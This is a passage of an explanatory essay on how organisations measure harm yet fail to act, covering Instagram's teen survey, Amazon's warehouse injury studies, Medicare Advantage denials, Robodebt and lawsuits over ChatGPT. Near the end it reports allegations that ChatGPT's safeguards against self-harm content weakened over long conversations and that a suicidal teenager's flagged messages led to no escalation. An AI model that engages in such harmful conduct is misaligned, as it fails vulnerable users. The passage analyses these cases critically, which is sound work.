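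Prevalence also leaves out anything the rules allow. Arturo Bejar led work on user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, then returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that during his first period there, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break the company's policies. The content looked harmless to outsiders in half of the experiences that teenagers flagged as most intense.

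He gave the example of his 16-year-old daughter, who posted about cars on Instagram and got a comment telling her to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her deeply, but it was far from breaking Instagram's rules, so it could not have counted toward prevalence.

### Instagram asks its users

In 2021, Bejar and his colleagues ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), a survey that asked Instagram users what had happened to them. CCDH puts the sample at almost 240,000 people, while *Meta's highest executives neglected to help prevent sexual harassment of children* (Tsuji, 2025), an interview with Bejar, gives 270,000 responses.

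The method appears in slides from Instagram (2024) that became a court exhibit. The survey went to a random sample of users between late June and early July. It covered 22 problems, and software picked five for each person. For each one, people could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, that it had happened longer ago, or that it had not happened. These are the shares who reported at least one of their five problems in the last seven days:

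| Age | At least one problem in the past week |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | 54.1% |
| 16–17 | 57.3% |
| 18–21 | 55.7% |
| 35–44 | 43.5% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |
| All respondents | 51.6% |

These figures are a poor measure of harm. The 22 problems include too many advertisements and app crashes, so some of the people in the table were merely annoyed. But nobody answered questions about all 22, so the share who had experienced at least one must have been higher than the table shows.

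Users' answers about particular problems are more informative. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 26% had seen discrimination and 11% had been bullied (Tsuji). According to court filings, nearly one in five in this age group had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images (Claims Journal, 2026), and about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to (Shepparton News).

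Bejar gave a higher figure for sexual advances, 24.4%, in an email to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021. In notes released with *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023), he explains that this was a percentage of those who had reported at least one problem, not of everyone in the age group. Taking 24.4% of the 54.1% in the table gives 13.2%, which matches the corrected figure. The rate among users of all ages was 11.9%, so adults reported nearly as many advances as young teenagers did.

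Usage data would have been a bad way to find these people. In the survey, people said that being impersonated, being unable to post and losing access to an account discouraged them most from posting, while unwanted advances and contact from fake accounts discouraged them least. A company that tracked how much people post would therefore notice a fault that blocked posting more easily than sexual messages to children. Some other harms did affect use. More than half of those who had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts said they had closed the app, although the survey did not establish how soon they came back.

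Complaint counts would also have missed most bad experiences. Bejar told Zuckerberg that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took the content down after 2% of those reports. At those rates, if 510,000 of every million users had a bad experience in a week, about 5,100 would report it and Instagram would remove the content in about 100 cases. Better forms can raise the number of complaints. In Bejar's earlier work at Facebook, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who started a form about bullying and harassment finished it. His team rewrote the questions in words that teenagers used, and 82% finished a later version, which had more steps and covered more problems.

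The survey also shows that a large company can include such questions in an experiment. Instagram sent the survey to ordinary users and to a holdout group that had not received recent safety changes, with a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more worry about how Instagram used their data.

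### How far to trust the survey

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a March 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal. His concern is reasonable, because the question about unwanted sexual advances did not define the term and people may misremember when something happened. Only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey and gave their age, so the results by age could be inaccurate if those who stopped early had different experiences.

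To limit false positives, the team included the option "more than 7 days ago" so that people with an older bad experience would not report it as recent. Even if only one in four of the 13% had described a real sexual advance, that would still be more than 3% of young teenagers every week.

Bejar argued that the gap between the survey and prevalence showed a flaw in the company's approach to harm. In the survey, 25.3% of Instagram users had witnessed hate in the past week, but hate speech made up only 0.05% of views on Facebook. These figures come from different apps and use different definitions. Both could be correct even for the same app and definition, since the example with 2,100 views gave 65%. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, was right on the narrow point that the surveys and prevalence did not conflict. He also said that Meta acted on both.

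It mattered more which of the two numbers managers had to improve. In the Wall Street Journal article *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Bejar and a colleague said that managers who had built careers on reducing prevalence weren't receptive to the survey. Bejar told Tsuji that goals based on the harm people experienced disappeared when senior executives reviewed them. Stone disputed that Meta had rejected the well-being team's approach.

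### What reached Meta's leaders

Bejar told the Senate that Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, expressed sympathy in her reply to his email but offered no plan. He said Mosseri asked for a meeting and Zuckerberg never replied.

Much more evidence came out in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, accusing it of designing its products to addict children. Meta settled with the states that month (ABC News, *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial*, 2026), so the jury never ruled on the testimony and documents.

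Bejar, the first witness, testified that one safety tool, Take a Break, was "designed to fail", according to The New Indian Express' *Meta safety tools 'designed to fail', former employee tells landmark US trial* (2026). That phrase is his opinion of Meta's intentions. Take a Break reminds people to stop scrolling, but at first they had to find it and turn it on themselves. According to an internal document, only 1.8% of teenagers used the tool at one point.

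Around the time Take a Break launched, Mosseri wrote publicly that more than 90% of the people who used it kept it on. He later confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the 1.8% figure, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Both figures can be true, because if 1.8% of teenagers used the feature and 90% of them kept it on, about 1.6% of teenagers had the reminders. Parents who read only the 90% figure could easily have thought that most teenagers had them.

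George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that his team had wanted Take a Break to be on by default for younger teenagers but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). If he is right, Meta refused the safety measure because it would have succeeded in reducing use. Meta made Take a Break the default for teenagers in late 2024, a year after the states had sued.

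In 2023, Instagram staff prepared slides for Mosseri showing that content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders had an audience two and a half times bigger among teenagers than among adults. According to messages shown in court, a company lawyer told them to remove such figures to "limit" his "exposure to this information". Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reports his reply that he had never taken part in a conversation about restricting what he saw and was "not trying to encourage my team to hide anything". He thought lawyers reviewed such material for accuracy.

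The messages show that a lawyer tried to keep the figures off the slides, but Mosseri may still have learned them. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that the instruction surprised him, but that he was eventually allowed to give the figures aloud and that the slides linked to reports containing them. Under questioning by Meta's lawyer, he said the presentation had been the "catalyst" for Instagram's teen accounts, which have more protective default settings.

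Still, the lawyer's instruction suggests one reason why staff's measurements of a harm might not reach the people who could act on it. A court may treat an executive who has seen the numbers as having known about the harm. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes other court documents, according to which Meta had rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

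Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had recognised that people can struggle with social media and tried to build tools to help them. Mosseri called Take a Break one disappointing feature among many. "There are no silver bullets to problems like this," he said. He also observed that only about one in 50 people post a photo or video to Instagram on a given day, so a 2% rate does not by itself make a feature a failure. But most people are content to leave posting to others, whereas teenagers who scroll for too long get no benefit from someone else's reminder.

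In an earlier trial, a state court in Los Angeles held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The court awarded her $6 million in total. Because the case concerned only her, it could not establish how many others were in her position.

### Doesn't the average user come out fine?

Experiments on large groups of users have found much less harm than the trials might suggest. Milli and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking software on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got people to stay off social media. These people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. That result is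 evidence against a large benefit to the average user, but it doesn't show a large harm.

According to Lerman, analyses that combine many studies consistently find that heavier users of digital platforms have worse mental health, but researchers still disagree about whether social media is the cause.

Meta made a similar case in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), a reply by its head of research to press reports that Instagram harmed teenage girls. Raychoudhury wrote that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, more of the girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. This usefully corrects the idea that Instagram is bad for every girl who uses it. But even if more girls say it helps with loneliness than say it hurts, that does not make the girls it hurts any less lonely.

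An average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a minority, as with dilution in an A/B test. Suppose quitting would raise well-being by one standard deviation for 2% of users and lower it by 0.01 standard deviations for everyone else. The average gain would be about 0.01 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

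A small average effect does rule out some patterns of harm. If a good experiment shows that a platform lowers average well-being by no more than 0.05 standard deviations, and nobody benefits, then at most 5% of users can be losing a full standard deviation. The harmed group can be larger only if other users gain enough to offset the additional losses. Critics who believe that social media is ruining the mental health of most teenagers have to explain why the experiments don't show it.

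Some researchers think the same content on the same platform affects different users differently, a model called differential susceptibility. A Common Sense Media (2024) survey of 1,274 Americans aged 14 to 22 supports this model. Medzerian (2026) reports on a study showing that the risks teens face online also vary by platform. A study of social media in general may therefore average a dangerous service with a fairly safe one.

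The feed experiments also can't measure spillover. If ranking encourages people to write angry posts, those posts will reach users of the newest-first feed too.

Experiments on feeds or quitting also don't address everything in Bejar's survey. A girl can still get messages from strangers after the order of posts in her feed changes. Of the people who reported unwanted sexual advances in the survey, 93.8% did not know the sender and 68.6% had received them by direct message. Researchers can know that these messages came through Instagram without running an experiment, though they would need one to find out how much lasting harm such messages do.

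## What happens to individuals when the target is speed or cost?

People can't leave a warehouse job, a health insurer or a government that claims they owe it money as easily as teenagers who get unwanted messages on Instagram can close the app. Organisations like these usually aim for speed or low cost. Records from Amazon's warehouses, the private insurers that cover older Americans and an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments show what managers wanted to improve, who got hurt and how the managers responded.

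### Speed in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon judges many warehouse workers by their "rate", the number of items they handle in an hour. If a worker hurts their back and somebody else takes over the station, the same number of items goes through, so the rate doesn't reflect the injury.

The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the consequences. The majority staff, who wrote it for the committee's chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The report is openly hostile to the company, and its most useful parts are the extracts from Amazon's own studies.

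In jobs with numerical quotas, software sends written warnings to the slowest 5% of workers, and enough warnings lead to dismissal. There is a slowest 5% however fast everyone works, so such a rule always produces warnings. In October 2020 Amazon warned only those who also worked at less than half the expected rate. That condition would make the rule much milder, but the committee's staff could not establish whether it still applied. In a published reply, Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because it bases them on what workers at each site actually achieve. This keeps the target within most people's reach, but also raises it whenever they speed up.

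### What Amazon's own studies found

In the first months of the pandemic, the injury rate at Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below its 2019 level. Amazon set up Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why. The project team examined more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible influences, including the weight people lifted, customer demand and disciplinary warnings. Work rate was among the factors most strongly correlated with injury. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. Every extra 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of a reported injury.

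When the pandemic began, Amazon paused the warnings and offered unlimited unpaid leave. The Soteria team asked to keep the pause and to test more generous time off, but senior leaders refused. According to the team's report of August 2020, the leaders wanted proposals that would lower the number of injuries without slowing the work or delaying deliveries. When warnings resumed that October, Amazon limited them to the slowest 3% of workers, but later went back to 5%.

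The team then studied what it called the "injury-productivity trade-off". It calculated that people who pick items from robot-carried shelves could go from 282 items an hour to 341 with no increase in injuries, if Amazon also filled every vacancy, issued many more warnings and increased unpaid time off by more than 600%. The committee found no sign that Amazon made these changes. By then, the aim was to raise output while holding injuries constant. As with the hijacked accounts at the invented company, this protects people only if the current level of harm is acceptable.

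Soteria's evidence that speed causes injury has gaps. Someone with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a warning for being slow and only then report the injury, which would make warnings look dangerous even if they were harmless. People with plenty of leave can rest a strained back at home without reporting it. The pandemic changed much else about warehouse work in the same weeks.

A trial of job rotation at an Amazon warehouse in Washington state is more direct evidence. Between April and June 2021, pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another task had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders, which are strains and sprains from repetition, awkward postures or heavy lifting. The average picking rate fell from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. One site would have few injuries in three months, so the 50% figure is imprecise. The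 committee found no evidence that Amazon made the scheme permanent, though the company says it rotates jobs in some form.

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds between one robot-carried shelf and the next. Amazon had another internal group, Core AI, analyse the team's data. Contrary to Soteria's conclusion about speed, Core AI found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slow workers might have greater "frailty", an intrinsic likelihood of injury. Core AI recommended against the pause, and Amazon dropped the proposal.

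But Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time, so it couldn't tell whether workers got hurt while working slowly or had slowed down because they were already hurt. Suppose 900 healthy people pick 250 items an hour and 4% of them get hurt in a year, while 100 people with old back injuries pick 100 an hour and 8% get hurt. The slow workers then have twice the injury rate of the fast ones, even if everyone would be safer at a lower speed. Core AI also had no data on the rates Amazon expected workers to meet, and many workers told the committee that fear of missing those rates made them work unsafely.

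Amazon now calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says the company never used it. Core AI's criticism is a fair reason to doubt the size of Soteria's effects, but it can't be why leaders refused the proposals in 2020, because Core AI did its analysis two years later.

Around 2021, a team working on Project Elderwand calculated how many picks a person's lower back can safely take. The upper limit was 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker did 2,398, and some sites went above 3,000. The team estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. It also estimated that every 100 extra picks raise the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, cutting the average by 458 picks to meet the limit would reduce the risk by only 3% or 4%. The 19.1% figure equals the percentage reduction in picks, so the team may simply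 have assumed that risk falls in proportion.

The team wanted software to temporarily stop assigning work to anyone picking too fast. Because this "could have a huge operational impact", the team first proposed a small trial. The trial's success would depend on how little it disrupted operations, and it would include too few people to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon says its pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective. Amazon's witness in a Washington state case said the problem was that the software could not enforce the limit. That is a reason to try another tool or lower the expected rate, but it is not evidence about whether fewer picks would mean fewer injuries. The limit never took effect, and some pickers told the committee that Amazon expected them to pick 350 items an hour.

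### Are Amazon's injuries falling?

Amazon's main reply is that it has sped up deliveries while reducing injuries, the opposite of what one would expect if speed caused injuries. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers. This explanation is reasonable, but it undermines the argument, because if deliveries got faster without anyone working faster, the trend can't show whether working faster hurts people.

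Amazon has had more success in court. It reports that a Washington state judge, after six weeks of testimony, threw out the state regulator's citations and ruled that the regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The ruling survived an appeal. Amazon also reports that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) agreed in a settlement to withdraw all but one of its ergonomic citations. These outcomes count in Amazon's favour, but they do not prove that the work is safe.

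Whether injuries have fallen much depends on which ones we count. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a union-backed analysis of the data Amazon submitted to OSHA, gives these rates per 100 full-time workers:

| Result of the injury | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker missed work | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Worker moved to light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other recorded injury | 0.6 | 0.4 |
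| All recorded injuries (rounded separately) | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Amazon highlights its rate of injuries that make people miss work, which it says fell by 75% between 2019 and 2023. In the table, that rate fell by more than half. But many more people went onto light duty because they couldn't do their normal jobs, and the first two rows together fell by only about 5%. Light duty may well be better for people than staying at home, but the lost-time rate can improve a great deal even when nearly as many people get hurt.

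Amazon compares its warehouses with the average for those with more than 1,000 employees, but its own sites account for 79% of the employment in that group, so that average largely reflects its own injury rate. In 2024, Amazon's warehouses had 6.2 recorded injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.7 at everyone else's. Amazon has since announced a 16% fall at its American warehouses in 2025, which would bring its rate to about 5.2.

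These rates leave out injuries that need only first aid and don't keep anyone from normal work. Amazon runs its own first-aid centres, and workers and safety staff told the committee that the centres delayed sending people to doctors. At one Texas warehouse, OSHA found that Amazon had classed only 7% of 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 as recordable. Many of the rest may have been small cuts and bruises. Amazon denies delaying treatment, says employees can see an outside doctor whenever they like, and describes the recording errors that OSHA found as minor and clerical. But if someone with a serious strain keeps accepting ice packs and painkillers, the injury may never be counted in the official rate.

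Injured workers may also have to fight over how badly hurt they are. *Amazon’s workers’ comp strategy backfires in Tennessee back injury case* (Santiago, October 2026) reported a court's finding that Amazon had sought a zero-percent impairment rating "under the guise of care".

### Cost and denied care

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for older people, and about 33 million members get it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans make doctors seek approval, known as prior authorization, before many expensive treatments. This can prevent waste. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, saved about $650 million over four years by requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation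 KFF.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, software that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, uses when patients need care after a hospital stay. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the news site STAT that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, or about five hours for a 20-day projection. If the goal applied to each patient, the projection would effectively be a limit. If it applied to an average, staff could give a slow healer more days only by giving someone else fewer. Because the goal covers only length of stay, a patient who goes home on schedule but too weak to climb the stairs would count as meeting it.

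The families of two UnitedHealth members who had died sued the company in 2023. *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* (Becker's) reports that in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that the company had broken its contracts. In its documents, UnitedHealth had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to 2017, including those on employees' incentives and projected savings, but not the software's source code. The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. The increase doesn't show how many of the additional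 denials were wrong.

A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that owns naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide and does not determine coverage, and that the lawsuit has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The court has not yet ruled on this. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about a defence UnitedHealth wanted to add and how to calculate damages, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

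### How many denials are wrong?

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials under appeal. The share of all denials that appeals corrected is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate:

0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093, or 9.3%.

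That is about 380,000 denials. The insurers upheld roughly another 90,000 on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 80.7% of all denials were wrong, because people choose which ones to appeal. If doctors appeal only when the insurer has made an obvious mistake, the denials they leave alone may be mostly correct. If people give up because they are ill, confused or short of time, those denials may contain just as many mistakes. Treating every reversal as the correction of an error, the same appeal data fit all of these cases:

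| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Total wrong denials | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380,000 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.1 million | 34% |
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 11.5% |

To find out which row is closest, someone would have to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Even the 380,000 is uncertain. KFF points out that some reversals may happen because the first request lacked a document. But the insurer itself decides these appeals, so it may have upheld some bad denials.

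Differences between insurers are equally hard to interpret. At Kaiser, patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of the time, so appeals changed fewer than 1% of denials. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may know what it will cover or may be reluctant to challenge it.

*Where prior authorization stands — and where data still falls short* (Becker's, 2026) cites a later KFF analysis, covering 2025, which found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests and reversed 67% of the denials that were appealed. Those figures come from a different set of disclosures, so the difference between 7.7% and 12% doesn't show that the denial rate rose by half in a year.

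When an insurer denies a treatment and nobody appeals, it saves the price of the treatment, whether or not the patient needed it. The same issue arises with WISeR, a trial that extended prior authorization in traditional Medicare to more services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, in six states on 1 January 2026. The trial tests the use of AI and other technology to review requests. A contractor paid a share of the savings would profit from every denial that stood, including the wrong ones, while a flat fee per review would give it no financial reason to prefer a denial.

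### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, in which the department spread a person's income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the department treated the difference as undeclared income.

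Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their income for the year is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. The scheme spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it treats them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight they were on benefits.

Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Someone who really earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to A$400 less. Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$5,200 for a person who owes nothing.

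The annual total in this example is right, but averaging produces errors when earnings are uneven, and people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or dropped. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that students are especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford warned about the method in 2017, and told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

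The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or roughly A$4,000 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

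Robodebt began as a budget measure. If someone paid a false debt, the payment counted towards the total recovered, just as payment of a real debt did. To disprove the debt, they had to realise the calculation was wrong and show what they had earned in particular fortnights, perhaps five years earlier.

Tribunals struck down the use of income averaging in numerous Robodebt cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using it against other people. By the end of 2016, the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government persisted until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

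### When only complaints reveal an error

In all three systems, people are most likely to get a mistake corrected if they have the time, health, money or knowledge to contest it. People without these resources help the operator meet its target. Amazon's rate includes items picked by someone who keeps working with a sore back, and Robodebt's recoveries included payments from people who owed nothing.

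In an invented example, an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions. Half affect people who are good at dealing with officials, and 40% of these people appeal. The other half affect people who are ill, speak little English or can't take time off work, and only 5% of them appeal. Everyone who appeals has an 80% chance of winning.

| Group | Wrong decisions | Appeals | Corrections | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
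| Better able to appeal | 500 | 200 | 160 | 340 |
| Less able to appeal | 500 | 25 | 20 | 480 |

The agency has made the same number of mistakes in each group, but 89% of its corrections are in the first. Managers who fix the problems that appeals reveal will naturally start with those that affect people who are good at appealing. If they also train software to favour decisions that save money and don't get reversed, it may learn to deny the second group more often. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if the software had no explicit information about who was ill or spoke little English, as long as other data correlated with those traits.

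To some extent, complaints pick out serious errors and filter out trivial ones, because people appeal when a lot is at stake. A complaints system also costs far less than investigating every decision. But a serious harm can take away the ability to complain. Someone recovering from a stroke may have far more to lose from an early discharge than someone with a mild sprain, yet be much less able to gather medical records and write an appeal.

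Amazon fits this pattern only in part. It keeps its own injury logs, and in 2025 more than 200,000 employees used its feedback tool to suggest safety improvements, so it doesn't depend on formal challenges to learn about injuries. Workers acting alone have a harder time getting outside scrutiny. At one New York warehouse, union members organised before they won a state investigation, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

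Counting successful complaints can also reward an operator for making it harder to complain. If Medicare Advantage patients and doctors had appealed half as many denials in 2024 and won just as often, reversals would have fallen from about 380,000 to 190,000. A manager who used reversals to measure mistakes would report a 50% improvement, even though another 190,000 people went without care their insurer would have approved on appeal.

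## Why can a system record its failures and keep failing?

An insurer can count every denial that it reverses on appeal and still deny the same treatment to the next patient who needs it. This is outcome monitoring, which means counting results after the event, with no rule that says what must follow from the count. For a recorded harm to change what an organisation does, roughly six things have to happen:

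1. A person or a piece of software detects the harm.
2. The harm crosses a threshold that calls for action.
3. A named person has the job of responding.
4. That person has the authority to change whatever is causing the harm.
5. Somebody pays a cost if nothing happens.
6. Somebody checks whether the response worked.

Outcome monitoring supplies only the first step, detection. Suppose each of the six steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six work for a given harm is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Perfect detection would raise that to only 33%, and if nobody has the authority to act, the chance is zero however good the detection is. In a real organisation, an engineer who hears about a fault may fix it without going through every step, but the organisation can't count on that when the repair would cost it money.

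The tribunals that ruled against Robodebt's income averaging had no authority over the scheme because each could decide only the case in front of it. Meta disbanded its anti-scam team for China after the team had confirmed that its remedy worked.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and took his own life on 11 April 2025. Most public information about his conversations with it comes from the *First Amended Complaint* that the law firm Edelson PC filed for his parents. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

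According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for the probability that it involved self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". By March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day. OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although they cut off requests for song lyrics and other copyrighted text.

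If all this is right, detection mostly worked, but it failed at the worst moment. The last photograph Adam sent, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm. A system that used his whole history would not have depended on that score.

How the scores were produced could matter a good deal at trial. Adam's parents found the conversations by searching his devices. If their lawyers then produced the scores by running OpenAI's publicly available moderation tool on the messages, the scores would prove that the software could detect the danger, but not that it did so at the time.

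In its reply, filed in court in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history makes it harder to prove that the chatbot caused his death, but people who are already at risk may also be the ones most affected by a chatbot's answers.

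The 100 referrals are a reasonable defence against the charge that ChatGPT ignored the danger. They also suggest that nobody was checking whether the referrals worked. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same kind of response, and the family says the flagged messages became more frequent over the same period.

It is less obvious that OpenAI should have ended the conversations. Refusing to print a song harms nobody, but a suicidal teenager whose conversation is cut off might feel rejected and turn to something worse. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content until May 2024, when the company instead instructed it to let people who discuss suicide "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. The lawyers see this change as a way to keep people using the product, though many people would defend it as kinder than a refusal.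 But a company that keeps the conversation open can still pass it to a trained person or warn a parent. OpenAI introduced parental alerts in the autumn of 2025, after Adam's death. If parents have linked their account to their teenager's, OpenAI may now notify them in rare cases when software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress.

OpenAI's testing may also have given it false confidence. The complaint cites the company's own results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. On requests for self-harm instructions, the model scored 100% in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The second figure came out in August 2025, more than a year after the model's release. That month OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

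The case is still in its early stages. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 others in early 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 suits by December. The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, which would take it outside the stricter rules of product liability.

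A newer suit in the group concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. If that is true, the changes OpenAI made after Adam's death did not fully fix the problem.

### Why 377 flags might reach nobody

A company with hundreds of millions of users gets far more flags than its staff can read. According to the complaint, OpenAI's documentation lists the moderation software's accuracy on self-harm as up to 99.8%. Suppose 800 million people each send 100 harmless messages a week and the software wrongly flags 0.2% of them. Each user then has a 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of at least one false flag that week, so about 145 million people would be wrongly flagged. If a single flag is enough to trigger action,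 that action has to be automatic and cheap, such as showing a helpline number.

Counting flags per person would greatly reduce false alarms. If the errors were independent, only about two users in a million, or roughly 1,600 people, would collect five or more false flags in a week. Adam allegedly collected more than 20. Real errors are not independent, since a novelist or a nurse may write about suicide every day, so the number of false alarms would be much higher. But a rule based on a person's flags over time would at least separate someone like Adam from the millions who had set off the filter once.

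Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations in this way. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message can look harmless alone but belong to a worrying pattern, and says it has made ChatGPT better at recognising such patterns in long conversations.

### Tumbler Ridge

In another case, a flag did reach people at OpenAI. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

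OpenAI banned the shooting suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). Software had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a police referral. Employees had discussed whether to report her, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026).

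OpenAI had detected the danger, and it had people with the job and the authority to respond. By its own explanation, the problem was its threshold for reporting. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the same account.

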